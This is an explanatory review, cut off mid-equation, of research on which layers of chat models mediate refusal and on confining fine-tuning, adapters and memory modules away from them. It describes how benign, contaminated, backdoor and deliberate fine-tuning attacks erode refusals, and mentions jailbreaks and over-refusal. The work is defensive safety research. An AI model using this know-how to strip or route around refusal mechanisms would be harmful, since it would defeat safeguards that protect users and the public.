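# Safety-mediating layers and the placement of adapters and memory modules in language models

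## How layers, adapters and memory modules fit together

Safety-trained chat models refuse many harmful requests. Several studies report that these models recognize such requests, and determine whether to refuse them, mostly in a band of layers near the middle of the network. These can be called safety-mediating layers. The findings matter in practice because developers and customers train models on new tasks after release, and researchers are working on systems that update themselves continually. If refusal depends on a known part of the network, new learning might be confined to other parts without affecting refusal.

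A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in today's deployed frontier models they stay fixed during use. Developers gather feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* treats this separation of training from use as the key property of current systems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that if every conversation changed the weights, even well-meaning users would probably make the model forget its initial training over time. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as still under research.

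Customers, though, can already change weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) considers a service in which a provider aligns a model, a customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model on the data and hosts the result. The provider chooses which weights may change but doesn't control what the customer uploads. The data may be clean, contain some harmful examples by accident, or come from someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. A placement rule could work well in one of these situations and fail in another.

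### Layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these studies, has 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately.

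A layer adds its output to the vector that came in and does not replace it. With $h_l$ for the vector entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ for everything the layer computes,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

The notation leaves out that attention also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) unrolls the recurrence into a sum, in which the last layer's output equals the original token vector plus the contribution of every layer. The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. What a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it. The paper also reports hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it from the stream and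 adding its negative.

This complicates any plan to protect a band of layers. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, and freezing a layer means leaving its weights unchanged. The function $f_l$ then stays the same, but its input vector $h_l$ can still change.

Suppose a developer freezes layers 10 to 15 of a 32-layer model. If training changes layer 3, the vector arriving at layer 10 changes from $h_{10}$ to $h_{10} + \delta$, and the frozen layer computes $f_{10}(h_{10} + \delta)$, which may differ greatly from its original output. The error signal also passes back through the frozen layers, so the layers below can learn to produce inputs that make the frozen layers give the output that training rewards. If training changes only layers 16 and up, the frozen layers compute exactly what they did before for any given text, but the later layers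 can learn to ignore or cancel their contribution.

### Adapters and memory layers

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive, and for a large model each new task leaves behind another complete copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

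If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step. In practice, a constant also scales the product $BA$.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values in a low-rank adapter as the rank times the sum of the two matrix dimensions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 values, or 1/128 of the 16,777,216 entries in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

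Developers can attach such adapters to any subset of a model's matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, not the feed-forward networks. With adapters, the base weights stay fixed both inside and outside a protected band, so "freezing a band" here means placing no adapter in it. Fixed base weights don't guarantee that a layer behaves as before, because a layer with an adapter computes with $W'$. A developer can also merge the product $BA$ into the matrix before deployment, which leaves an ordinary changed weight. The advantage of keeping $W$ is that subtracting $BA$ restores the original model.

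*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaces a layer's feed-forward network with a memory layer, which looks up each token in a large trainable table and uses only the few best-matching entries. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts by updating selected entries of such a table while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Adapters, memory layers and hand-picked sets of weights can all serve as a confined learning module, the only part of the model that later training may change.

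### Measuring refusal and safety

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model explicitly declines. The unsafe rate is the share of its answers to harmful requests that a separate classifier judges harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model may give a harmless answer without declining, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous.

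Papers use the name "attack success rate" for both unsafe rates and rates based on refusals. Alssum and colleagues compute theirs with Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta trained to flag unsafe content, so it is an unsafe rate. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) searches the answers for common refusal phrases, so its figure is in effect one minus a refusal rate.

Measuring how often a model complies with unsafe questions can lead to a different conclusion than measuring how often its answers are harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, and for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. The results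 also depended on the choice of questions. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

Their oddest result concerns models trained on multiple-choice science questions. Some of these models answered every prompt with a single letter, including requests for dangerous help, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. The unsafe rate alone would therefore suggest that the models had become less safe, when they had lost the ability to write a sentence.

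Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. The benchmark XSTest contains 250 such safe prompts. Protection methods need to be tested for over-refusal because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests. In one of Alssum and colleagues' tests, which used programming data that was one-tenth harmful, a defence called Lisa, which mixes safety examples into the training, cut the unsafe rate from 86.9% to 1.2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.9% to 23.5%.

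### Probes and activation patching

Behavioural measures don't reveal why a model fails. A model may comply with a harmful request because it no longer distinguishes such requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less often. Researchers distinguish between these causes by examining activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes a request.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. It is usually linear and computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. After fine-tuning, a researcher can fit a new probe or apply the old one unchanged. A new probe can succeed if the information is present in any linear form, but the old one succeeds only if the information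 is still encoded in the same direction as in the original model.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, applied old probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless scores, measured relative to their spread, had shrunk to a median 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held up.

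A probe's success shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. Scores this close to perfect also raise the concern that the probe may have learned the style of the collections the requests came from. When Cao and colleagues checked requests from other sources, the probes were weaker from the start, but the contrast between the two positions remained.

Activation patching tests causes more directly. The researcher runs two models on the same prompt, copies the activation of one (the donor) into the other (the recipient) at a chosen layer and token, and lets the recipient finish the computation. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, did this between a safety-trained model and a version of it that had lost its refusals. They measured a margin $m$, the score of the likeliest refusal word minus that of the likeliest compliance word at the start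 of the answer, and defined the effect of a patch at layer $l$ as

$$\text{Effect}(l) = \frac{m_{\text{patched at } l} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means one patch carried over the whole difference between the models. Copying a layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one tests whether it is enough to restore refusal, and copying the other way tests whether the safe model still refuses without it.

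Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth, and that a patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Their conclusion that the final layer is the main cause of the change seems too strong, because the residual stream there is the sum of everything before it, and the model predicts the next word directly from that vector. A patch at that layer therefore carries over nearly the whole difference, wherever the damage arose. A more informative measure is the recovery depth, the shallowest layer at which the original model's activations bring back at least half of the refusal that patching can recover.

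### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

This matters mainly because harmless training often affects refusal. According to Alssum and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can push a model towards harmful answers even when the training data are benign.

Later work has confirmed the effect on newer models. Cao and colleagues trained 138 versions and found that refusal weakened in 84 of them, meaning that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. It began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead.

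How much safety a model loses depends a good deal on the amount and kind of training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the unsafe rate of the same model from 6.2% to 75.4%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Because of that damage, the result is a poor guide to careful fine-tuning. The LoRA runs are better evidence, since the model mostly kept its general ability. Its unsafe rate did not rise with 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000. So LoRA delays the loss of safety but does not prevent it, at least with these settings.

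Benign training does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it could leave a model safer or less safe, depending on the model, the data and how safety was measured. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found the effect so inconsistent that they added harmful examples to get a controlled test. Training on school mathematics did little harm in most of Cao and colleagues' models, but it produced an unsafe rate of 66.0% in Alssum and colleagues' main experiment. Alssum and colleagues had safety-trained a base model themselves on 10,000 examples, and such training may wear off more easily than a commercial developer's. They also trained for longer than Cao and colleagues did.

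Researchers disagree about what a model loses when fine-tuning makes it less safe. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Cao and colleagues' probing results are evidence against the simplest version of that view, in which the model forgets which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues' results are also evidence against it, because ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero after a 100-example fine-tune. These findings complicate the choice of where to place adapters and memory modules. If the model can still recognize harmful requests after ordinary training, the part that needs protection is whatever turns recognition into refusal, and that may lie in different layers from the recognition itself.

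Contaminated training data greatly increase the unsafe rate. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, training a model to classify film reviews left an unsafe rate of 6.2% when the data were clean and 78.3% when a tenth of the data consisted of harmful examples.

### The case for placement

Written out, the argument for putting new learning away from the safety-mediating layers has five premises, and it needs all of them.

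1. Safety is concentrated in certain layers. Harm recognition, or the decision to refuse, must depend on those layers far more than on the rest, even though every layer adds to the same stream.

2. Researchers can find those layers reliably. Different methods should point to roughly the same band in the same model, and a change of prompts should not move it much.

3. Leaving the weights of those layers alone preserves their function. Since the layers work on whatever the earlier ones send them, this requires that training below the band does not shift its inputs too far.

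4. Changes elsewhere cannot undo that function. For ordinary drift a weaker claim would do, namely that training on harmless data does not happen to undo it. Against someone who trains on harmful examples on purpose, "cannot" has to be meant literally, because the training itself will search for a way around the band.

5. Useful learning remains possible elsewhere. If the protected layers are also the ones that new tasks most need to change, a developer pays for the protection with a model that learns less.

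## The safety-layers study and its proposal to freeze them

In August 2024, Li, Yao and colleagues reported in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* that a short run of middle layers is crucial for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones in safety-trained chat models. They called these "safety layers" and proposed freezing them during any further training. A revised version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They studied four small open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat from Meta, gemma-2b-it from Google and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct from Microsoft.

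The authors first compare activations to find the band's rough position, then change the weights to determine where it begins and ends.

### Where the similarity curves part

A chat model receives each request inside a fixed template that ends with the same few tokens whatever the user wrote. The last token and its vector on entering the first layer are therefore the same for a question about baking and a question about explosives. Attention then adds information about the request to that vector layer by layer, and by the final layer the vector has to determine whether the answer opens with a refusal. Li and colleagues wanted to know at which layer harmful and harmless requests start to produce different vectors.

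Their measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it ignores their lengths. The authors compute it at every layer for pairs of normal requests, pairs of malicious requests, and mixed pairs. Two normal requests already differ in topic and wording, so the normal-normal pairs supply a baseline. With $N$ and $N'$ for normal requests and $M$ for a malicious one, the gap at layer $l$ is

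$$G_l = \text{mean} \cos\big(h_l(N), h_l(N')\big) - \text{mean} \cos\big(h_l(N), h_l(M)\big).$$

In all four models, the two curves separate in the middle layers. $G_l$ would stay near zero if harmfulness had no effect on the activations beyond that of ordinary differences in topic.

The authors also plot the gap as an angle, which helps because cosine similarity changes little between small angles. A drop in similarity from 0.99 to 0.98 corresponds to about 3.4 degrees, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 corresponds to only about 1.3 degrees. In the early layers, where all the vectors are still close together, the gap may therefore be larger than it looks on the cosine plot.

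The malicious requests may differ from the normal ones in more than harmfulness. For example, they may be shorter or begin with "how to" more often, which would also separate the curves. The authors partly addressed this by running the same comparison on the pre-trained versions of three of the models, from before safety training, and did not find the same gap. (Microsoft never released a pre-trained Phi-3, so that model could not be compared.) Baek, in seminar slides also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, takes this to mean that the layers emerge from safety training and are not a generic property of language models.

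That seems plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. A pre-trained model has not learned to answer in the chat format, so there is little reason to expect it to gather a summary of the request at the last token of a template. It might still distinguish harmful from harmless text at some other token. The comparison does show that training a model into a safe assistant changes what happens at the position where the answer begins.

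Cosine similarity is also a rather blunt instrument for finding where a distinction first arises. Suppose two requests give the same vector of length 1, except that harmfulness adds a component of length $\varepsilon$ in a perpendicular direction. Their similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2},$$

so a shift of a tenth of the vector's length lowers it by only 0.005. A probe's score, by contrast, changes in direct proportion to $\varepsilon$. The curves therefore part where the difference becomes large compared with everything else in the residual stream, and a probe might find it several layers earlier. They are even less help with the upper end of the band. Since contributions to the stream tend to persist, the gap can continue long after the layers that produced it.

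### Over-refusal as a gauge

The safety-layers study finds where the band of safety layers begins and ends by multiplying the weights in a candidate run of layers by a constant $\alpha$ and observing how the model's behaviour changes. If the run contains the layers that produce refusals, a constant above 1 should make the model more likely to refuse, and a constant below 1 should make it less safe.

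Plainly harmful requests are a poor test of $\alpha > 1$ because a safety-trained model already refuses nearly all of them, and making it more cautious can't raise a refusal rate of 99% by much. The authors instead count how often the model refuses 721 harmless questions that contain dangerous-looking words, such as "How to kill the process?" Many of these questions are close to the point where the model could either answer or refuse.

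A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose the probability $p$ of refusing follows a logistic curve in some underlying refusal score $s$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 for a question the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 for one it refuses 99% of the time. The same small push is about 25 times as visible on the borderline question.

The search then moves one end of the band at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scaling layers 6 to 11 gives 300 over-refusals, scaling 6 to 12 gives 340 and scaling 6 to 13 gives 320. The upper end is then layer 12. The authors attribute the fall to dilution, because amplifying a layer that has little to do with safety reduces the share of safety-related weights in the whole. They find the lower end by the same kind of comparison.

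*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) calls the method SafeLayer and contrasts it with three methods that score network components directly. SafeLayer includes a layer in the band because doing so raises a count, without giving that layer its own safety score. Whether a layer raises the count may depend on which other layers the researcher has already scaled.

The procedure relies on several assumptions, the first being that over-refusal and proper refusal come from the same mechanism. This is reasonable, since both produce the same kind of answer and appear to result from safety training, but it may not hold exactly. Some layers might respond mainly to alarming verbs and others to the user's intent, and a count of over-refusals would be biased toward the layers that respond to verbs.

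Another assumption is that enlarging a layer's weights strengthens its function without changing it. This is only roughly true, because a transformer layer isn't linear. Suppose every attention matrix in a layer is multiplied by 1.1. The value and output matrices are applied in sequence, so the layer's attention output grows by 21% for the same pattern of attention. But the query and key matrices also raise the attention scores by 21%, which changes the pattern by concentrating attention on fewer tokens. Later layers normalize the residual stream before reading it, so a larger contribution from one band also makes the other contributions relatively smaller. When over-refusals fall as the band grows, the added layer may be irrelevant to safety, as the authors suppose, or the scaling may have begun to disrupt the computation.

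The procedure also assumes that the safety layers form one continuous band. It starts from such a band and extends or shortens it, so it will return a continuous band even if refusal depends on two separate groups of layers, or on a few attention heads scattered through the network.

Finally, the result depends on the 721 questions. Baek lists the set's size and proprietary status among the study's limitations. If a model refuses about half of the questions, the standard error of the count is about 13 questions. Comparing two bands on the same questions is more precise, because a question that is hard for one scaled model tends to be hard for the other. Still, where neighbouring candidates differ by a few over-refusals, another set of questions could easily move the end of the band by a layer or so.

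### The bands and the three stages

Baek's slides give the final bands. The total number of layers in each model puts them in proportion.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Number in the band | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 7 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 9 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 6 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 5 | 16% |

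"Middle" is a slightly loose description, because the bands in the two Llama models lie mostly in the second quarter of the network and only gemma's is centred on the midpoint. Three of the four bands start at layer 6, but that is a third of the way up gemma and less than a fifth of the way up the Llamas. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model, since neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed fraction of the depth would carry over. The close match between the two Llamas is encouraging, although they come from the same company and have similar designs.

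A different method might not identify the same layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues also use the term "safety layers" in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, but they report that the critical ones are among the network's early layers.

The authors infer from these results that the whole network works in three stages. The layers below the band make a first pass over the wording, which the authors call preliminary sentence confirmation. The band detects malicious intent. The layers above it handle semantic analysis and understanding, which the model uses to produce its answer.

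The order is a little surprising, because recognizing malicious intent would seem to require some understanding of the sentence. Distinguishing a request to kill a process from a request to kill a person, for example, depends on what the words mean. Perhaps the band works from a rough reading of the request, which later layers refine. That would also explain over-refusal, since a detector working from a rough reading will sometimes react to the verb and miss the object. This is an inference from the study's account and would need its own test, such as checking whether the layers above the band correctly represent "process" as software in the cases where the model refuses.

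The evidence for the three stages comes from attention scores, which indicate the tokens each layer draws on, and from a layer-transplant experiment, which replaces one set of layers with another. The transplant is stronger evidence because it changes the computation rather than only describing it. However, because layers pass vectors along the residual stream, a transplanted layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, and so does the layer after it. If the model then loses an ability, the cause may be the missing layers or a mismatch between the transplanted layers and their neighbours. The three stages are best taken as a rough guide to what changes with depth. SPPFT, the training method based on these findings, relies only on the band of safety layers, not on the three stages.

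### Training everything outside the band

SPPFT stands for Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual but leaves the weights in the band unchanged. With $S$ for the set of safety layers, $\theta_l$ for the weights of layer $l$, $L$ for the error on the training data and $\eta$ for the step size, a basic training step is

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta_l & \text{if } l \in S, \\ \theta_l - \eta \, \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

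Freezing the safety layers requires very few other changes to training. The developer doesn't need safety examples, a second model or an extra term in the training objective, and can implement the method in a few lines of code once the band of safety layers is known.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* points out that freezing the layers also saves some computation. Training doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights or store the running averages that common training algorithms keep for every weight they adjust. The saving is modest compared with LoRA's. Seven layers of Llama-3-8B hold about 1.5 billion of its 8 billion weights, so SPPFT still trains roughly four-fifths of the model.

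SPPFT is a demanding test of whether the band's position matters because it leaves the layers on both sides trainable. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that means about half a dozen layers below the band and nearly twenty above it. If the model stays safe anyway, training those layers on the data used did not disturb its safety much.

The study used four kinds of training data: normal examples; an "implicit attack" set, meant to weaken refusals without openly harmful content; a backdoor set, of the kind an attacker uses to tie a behaviour to some feature of the prompt; and data with malicious examples mixed in. The harmful rate, the outcome measure, is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. The average rises in that rate for the first three kinds, in percentage points, were as follows.

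| Training data | Rise with full fine-tuning | Rise with the band frozen | Share of the rise avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.53 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Implicit attack | 58.03 | 2.84 | 95% |
| Backdoor | 57.93 | 4.42 | 92% |

These effects are large. The row for normal data matters most to a company that only wants to adapt a model to its own documents. In that row, SPPFT reduced an average rise of about 25 points to less than four. Some damage remained, and individual models may have done worse than the average.

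The rise that remains with the band frozen is also about the same for all three datasets, at roughly three to four points, even though full fine-tuning did more than twice as much damage with the implicit and backdoor sets as with normal data. If the trainable layers could easily make up for the frozen ones, the more damaging data should still have produced a larger rise. The pattern fits the authors' view that these datasets do most of their harm by changing the band itself.

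The models trained with SPPFT did about as well on their tasks as the fully fine-tuned ones, which is evidence against the explanation that SPPFT preserves safety because the model learns less of everything. It also supports the idea that useful learning remains possible outside the frozen layers, at least for the kind of fine-tuning tested. A small chat model that learns to answer in a new style or domain mostly reuses abilities it already has. Teaching it a large body of new facts, or a skill it lacks, might depend more on the frozen layers, and similar scores on easier tasks wouldn't show that.

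### Does it have to be these layers?

Freezing any part of a network limits how much training can change it, so SPPFT might protect models because it freezes some layers, regardless of which ones. To test this, the authors ran a control that froze other layers and trained the rest, including the safety layers. It did not protect the models comparably. This control matters more to the argument than any single number in the results, because without it the localization procedure might be unnecessary.

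The comparison is more convincing the more closely the alternative layers resemble the band. The top of the network is a weak comparison because almost anyone would expect its layers to behave differently from the middle ones. A run of equal length that starts just above or just below the band is a much stronger comparison, and would also show how precise the ends have to be. If freezing layers 8 to 14 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked as well as freezing 6 to 12, the broad claim about a middle region would still hold, but the careful counting of over-refusals would have added little.

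The authors also compared their method with one that freezes individual neurons, which it selects as security-related using a technique from Wei and colleagues. That did not preserve safety either, and they take this as support for protecting whole layers rather than individual neurons. However, Li and Kim (2024) report in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that freezing the right neuron-level components does keep a model safe.

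The authors found the band without fine-tuning anything. They first compared activations on normal and malicious requests, then set the band's ends by scaling weights and counting refusals of harmless questions. After that, they tested the band with harmful requests after fine-tuning. If the band merely reflected quirks of the 721 questions, there would be no particular reason to expect that freezing it would protect a model against fine-tuning on quite different data. Freezing it did protect the models, which is decent evidence that the two stages identify something real about where these models' safety is vulnerable.

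The SPPFT result is weaker evidence about what the layers do. A frozen band that preserves refusals might recognize harm, turn that recognition into refusal, or carry a more general feature of the chat format that refusal depends on. SPPFT would give the same result in each case, so researchers would need to use probes and patches on the trained models to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues' finding that harm remains recognizable after refusal has weakened fits poorly with Li and colleagues' account of the band as a detector of malicious intent.

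Other researchers have since used safety-sensitive layers to filter training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) selects such layers and uses their activations to find examples that look harmless but would make the model less safe, so that a developer can remove them before training. This method assumes less about the layers than SPPFT does, because they only have to carry a useful signal about the data, and it doesn't matter whether later training could work around them.

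### When the data contain harmful examples

The August 2024 abstract mentions only normal data and "non-malicious backdoor data", while the ICLR version refers more broadly to "fine-tuning attacks". The study includes tests on two of the models in which 5, 10 or 20% of the training data were malicious. In these tests too, freezing the band gave a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning.

In a set of 1,000 examples, the three proportions amount to 50, 100 and 200 harmful ones. Fifty might get in by accident when a company collects customer conversations without careful filtering, but 200 would be hard to miss and more likely to have been added deliberately. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing such defences, also separates benign data from data with low and high rates of harmful examples, and a defence can do well at one level and fail at another.

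Even when 20% of the training examples are harmful, most of the data still train the model to be an ordinary helpful assistant. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to include the other 80%, and can also train for longer or choose examples against which freezing the layers works poorly. The mixed sets are therefore better evidence about accidental contamination than about a determined attacker. Researchers later tested a band of frozen layers more directly against harmful examples.

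A cleverly worded prompt can also get a harmful answer from a model without further training. Baek notes that the study did not test its models against strong and varied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. SPPFT aims to preserve a model's existing safety during fine-tuning, so at best it would leave the model as vulnerable to jailbreaks as before. A fine-tuned model might also become easier to jailbreak while still refusing direct requests. The harmful rate would not reveal this, and only testing the model with jailbreaks before and after training would.

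## Where harm is recognized and where refusal is decided

Li and colleagues describe their band as the layers that detect malicious intent, but they choose its first and last layers by counting refusals. Harm recognition is the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The refusal decision is whatever makes an answer open with "I can't help with that" rather than "Sure". A layer could be essential to one and irrelevant to the other, so a layer that only helps recognize harm may be the wrong one to freeze.

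### Models that learned to reason and refused less

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for both the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse in the same models. They trained LoRA adapters in every layer of two Alibaba chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers). The training data was 10,000 worked problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a long "thinking" trace before the final answer. The data contained nothing harmful. A keyword search flagged 1.5% of the examples, nearly all because they mentioned ricin in a scientific context.

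Training roughly doubled the unsafe rate on 300 harmful requests, from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger, while scores on hard science and mathematics questions mostly did not fall. The increase did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B or in two small models from Google and Mistral, and the unsafe rate of Google's Gemma 3 4B fell from 12.7% to 5.0%. The study's account of the mechanism therefore rests on two models from one family.

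To find the affected layers, the authors compare each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. Imagine a table that gives the similarity between the activations for every pair of requests in the original model, and another such table for the fine-tuned model. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the two tables agree. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the original and fine-tuned activations at one layer, with one row per request and the average row subtracted. Then

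$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the requests kept the same arrangement relative to each other, apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale. The authors use $1 - \text{CKA}$ as the distance a layer has moved.

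Every layer moves somewhat when a model learns a new style of answer, so they divide the distance on harmful requests by the distance on harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

At layer 23 of the 3B model, the two distances are 0.181 and 0.080, a ratio of about 2.3, which is the highest in the network. Zhu and colleagues chose layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and 15 to 19 of the 7B model, and named them "safety-decision layers". Both ranges start just past the midpoint of the network, whereas Li and colleagues' ranges, in other models, start between a fifth and a third of the way through the layers.

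The choice of layers involved some judgment. Layer 6 of the 3B model has a ratio of 2.2, nearly as high as layer 23, but the authors discounted it because it hardly moved, which seems fair. In the 7B model, however, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, above the 1.25 of layer 19, and they moved more, by 0.06 to 0.09. A different cut-off could have put part of the region much lower in the model.

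CKA is also unaffected by a shift that all the harmful requests share, because the calculation subtracts the average activation. If fine-tuning pushed all 300 activations the same distance away from refusal, the CKA would stay at exactly 1, though the push might be enough to make the model comply.

### Two probes at every layer

The researchers then trained two probes at each layer on activations at the last token of the prompt. The harm probe was trained to distinguish the 300 harmful requests from 300 everyday instructions. The decision probe was trained only on the harmful requests to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, with the model's actual behaviour as the label. They fitted both probes separately for the original and the fine-tuned model.

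In both models, the harm probe scored about 0.98 before fine-tuning and the same or slightly higher afterward. At the chosen layers of the original models, the decision probe beat the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer (here "refuse"). After fine-tuning, it fell to that baseline at every layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it.

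This is probably right in outline, but the decision probe supports it less firmly than the word "collapse" implies. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so a probe that always predicted refusal would be right 91% of the time. The actual probe first did better at layer 18, where it scored 92.3% against a baseline of 91.7%, a difference of about two requests. The paper's introduction also describes the refusal rate as dropping to "the random-chance level", which confuses the probe's accuracy with the model's behavior. The fine-tuned models still withheld harmful answers to roughly three-quarters or more of the requests.

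A probe's accuracy can also fall to the baseline while the information is still present. After training, the 3B model began 46% of its answers to harmful requests with a thinking trace. About 42% of those answers were harmful, compared with 2% of the answers without a trace. Even a probe that could predict perfectly which requests would set off a trace would be most accurate if it predicted "refuse" every time, because fewer than half of the answers with traces were harmful. Its accuracy would then equal the baseline. A measure of how well the probe ranks requests by risk would have revealed the difference between requests that set off a trace and those that did not.

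Fine-tuning may also have moved the decision to a later token, as well as disrupting it in certain layers. In two-thirds of the harmful traces, the model explicitly raised safety or ethical concerns before going on to help, so it may now decide whether to comply while it writes the trace. If so, a probe at the end of the prompt reads the activations too early, whichever layer it uses. The 14B model fits this explanation. It almost never produced a trace, it became no less safe, and its decision probe improved slightly after training.

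The harm probe may have learned to distinguish the two collections by their vocabulary rather than by harmfulness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that word frequencies alone could separate a similar pair of collections, AdvBench and Alpaca, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. A model would retain information about which words a request contains after almost any fine-tuning, so a harm probe's score of 0.98 on such data may be weak evidence that the model's ability to recognize harm is intact.

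### A penalty on movement away from refusal

Zhu and colleagues used their chosen layers to design a remedy, the Safety-Direction Penalty. A direction is a fixed vector, and how far an activation extends along it indicates how strongly some property is present. For each of 520 harmful requests, they ran the original model on two conversations, one ending in a stock refusal and the other in a compliant reply. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a safety direction $s_l$ at each layer. Because both conversations contain the same request, this direction should reflect the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

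During fine-tuning, the method measures how far each layer's activation has moved along that direction and adds the squared movement to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \big[(h_l^{\text{new}} - h_l^{\text{old}}) \cdot s_l\big]^2,$$

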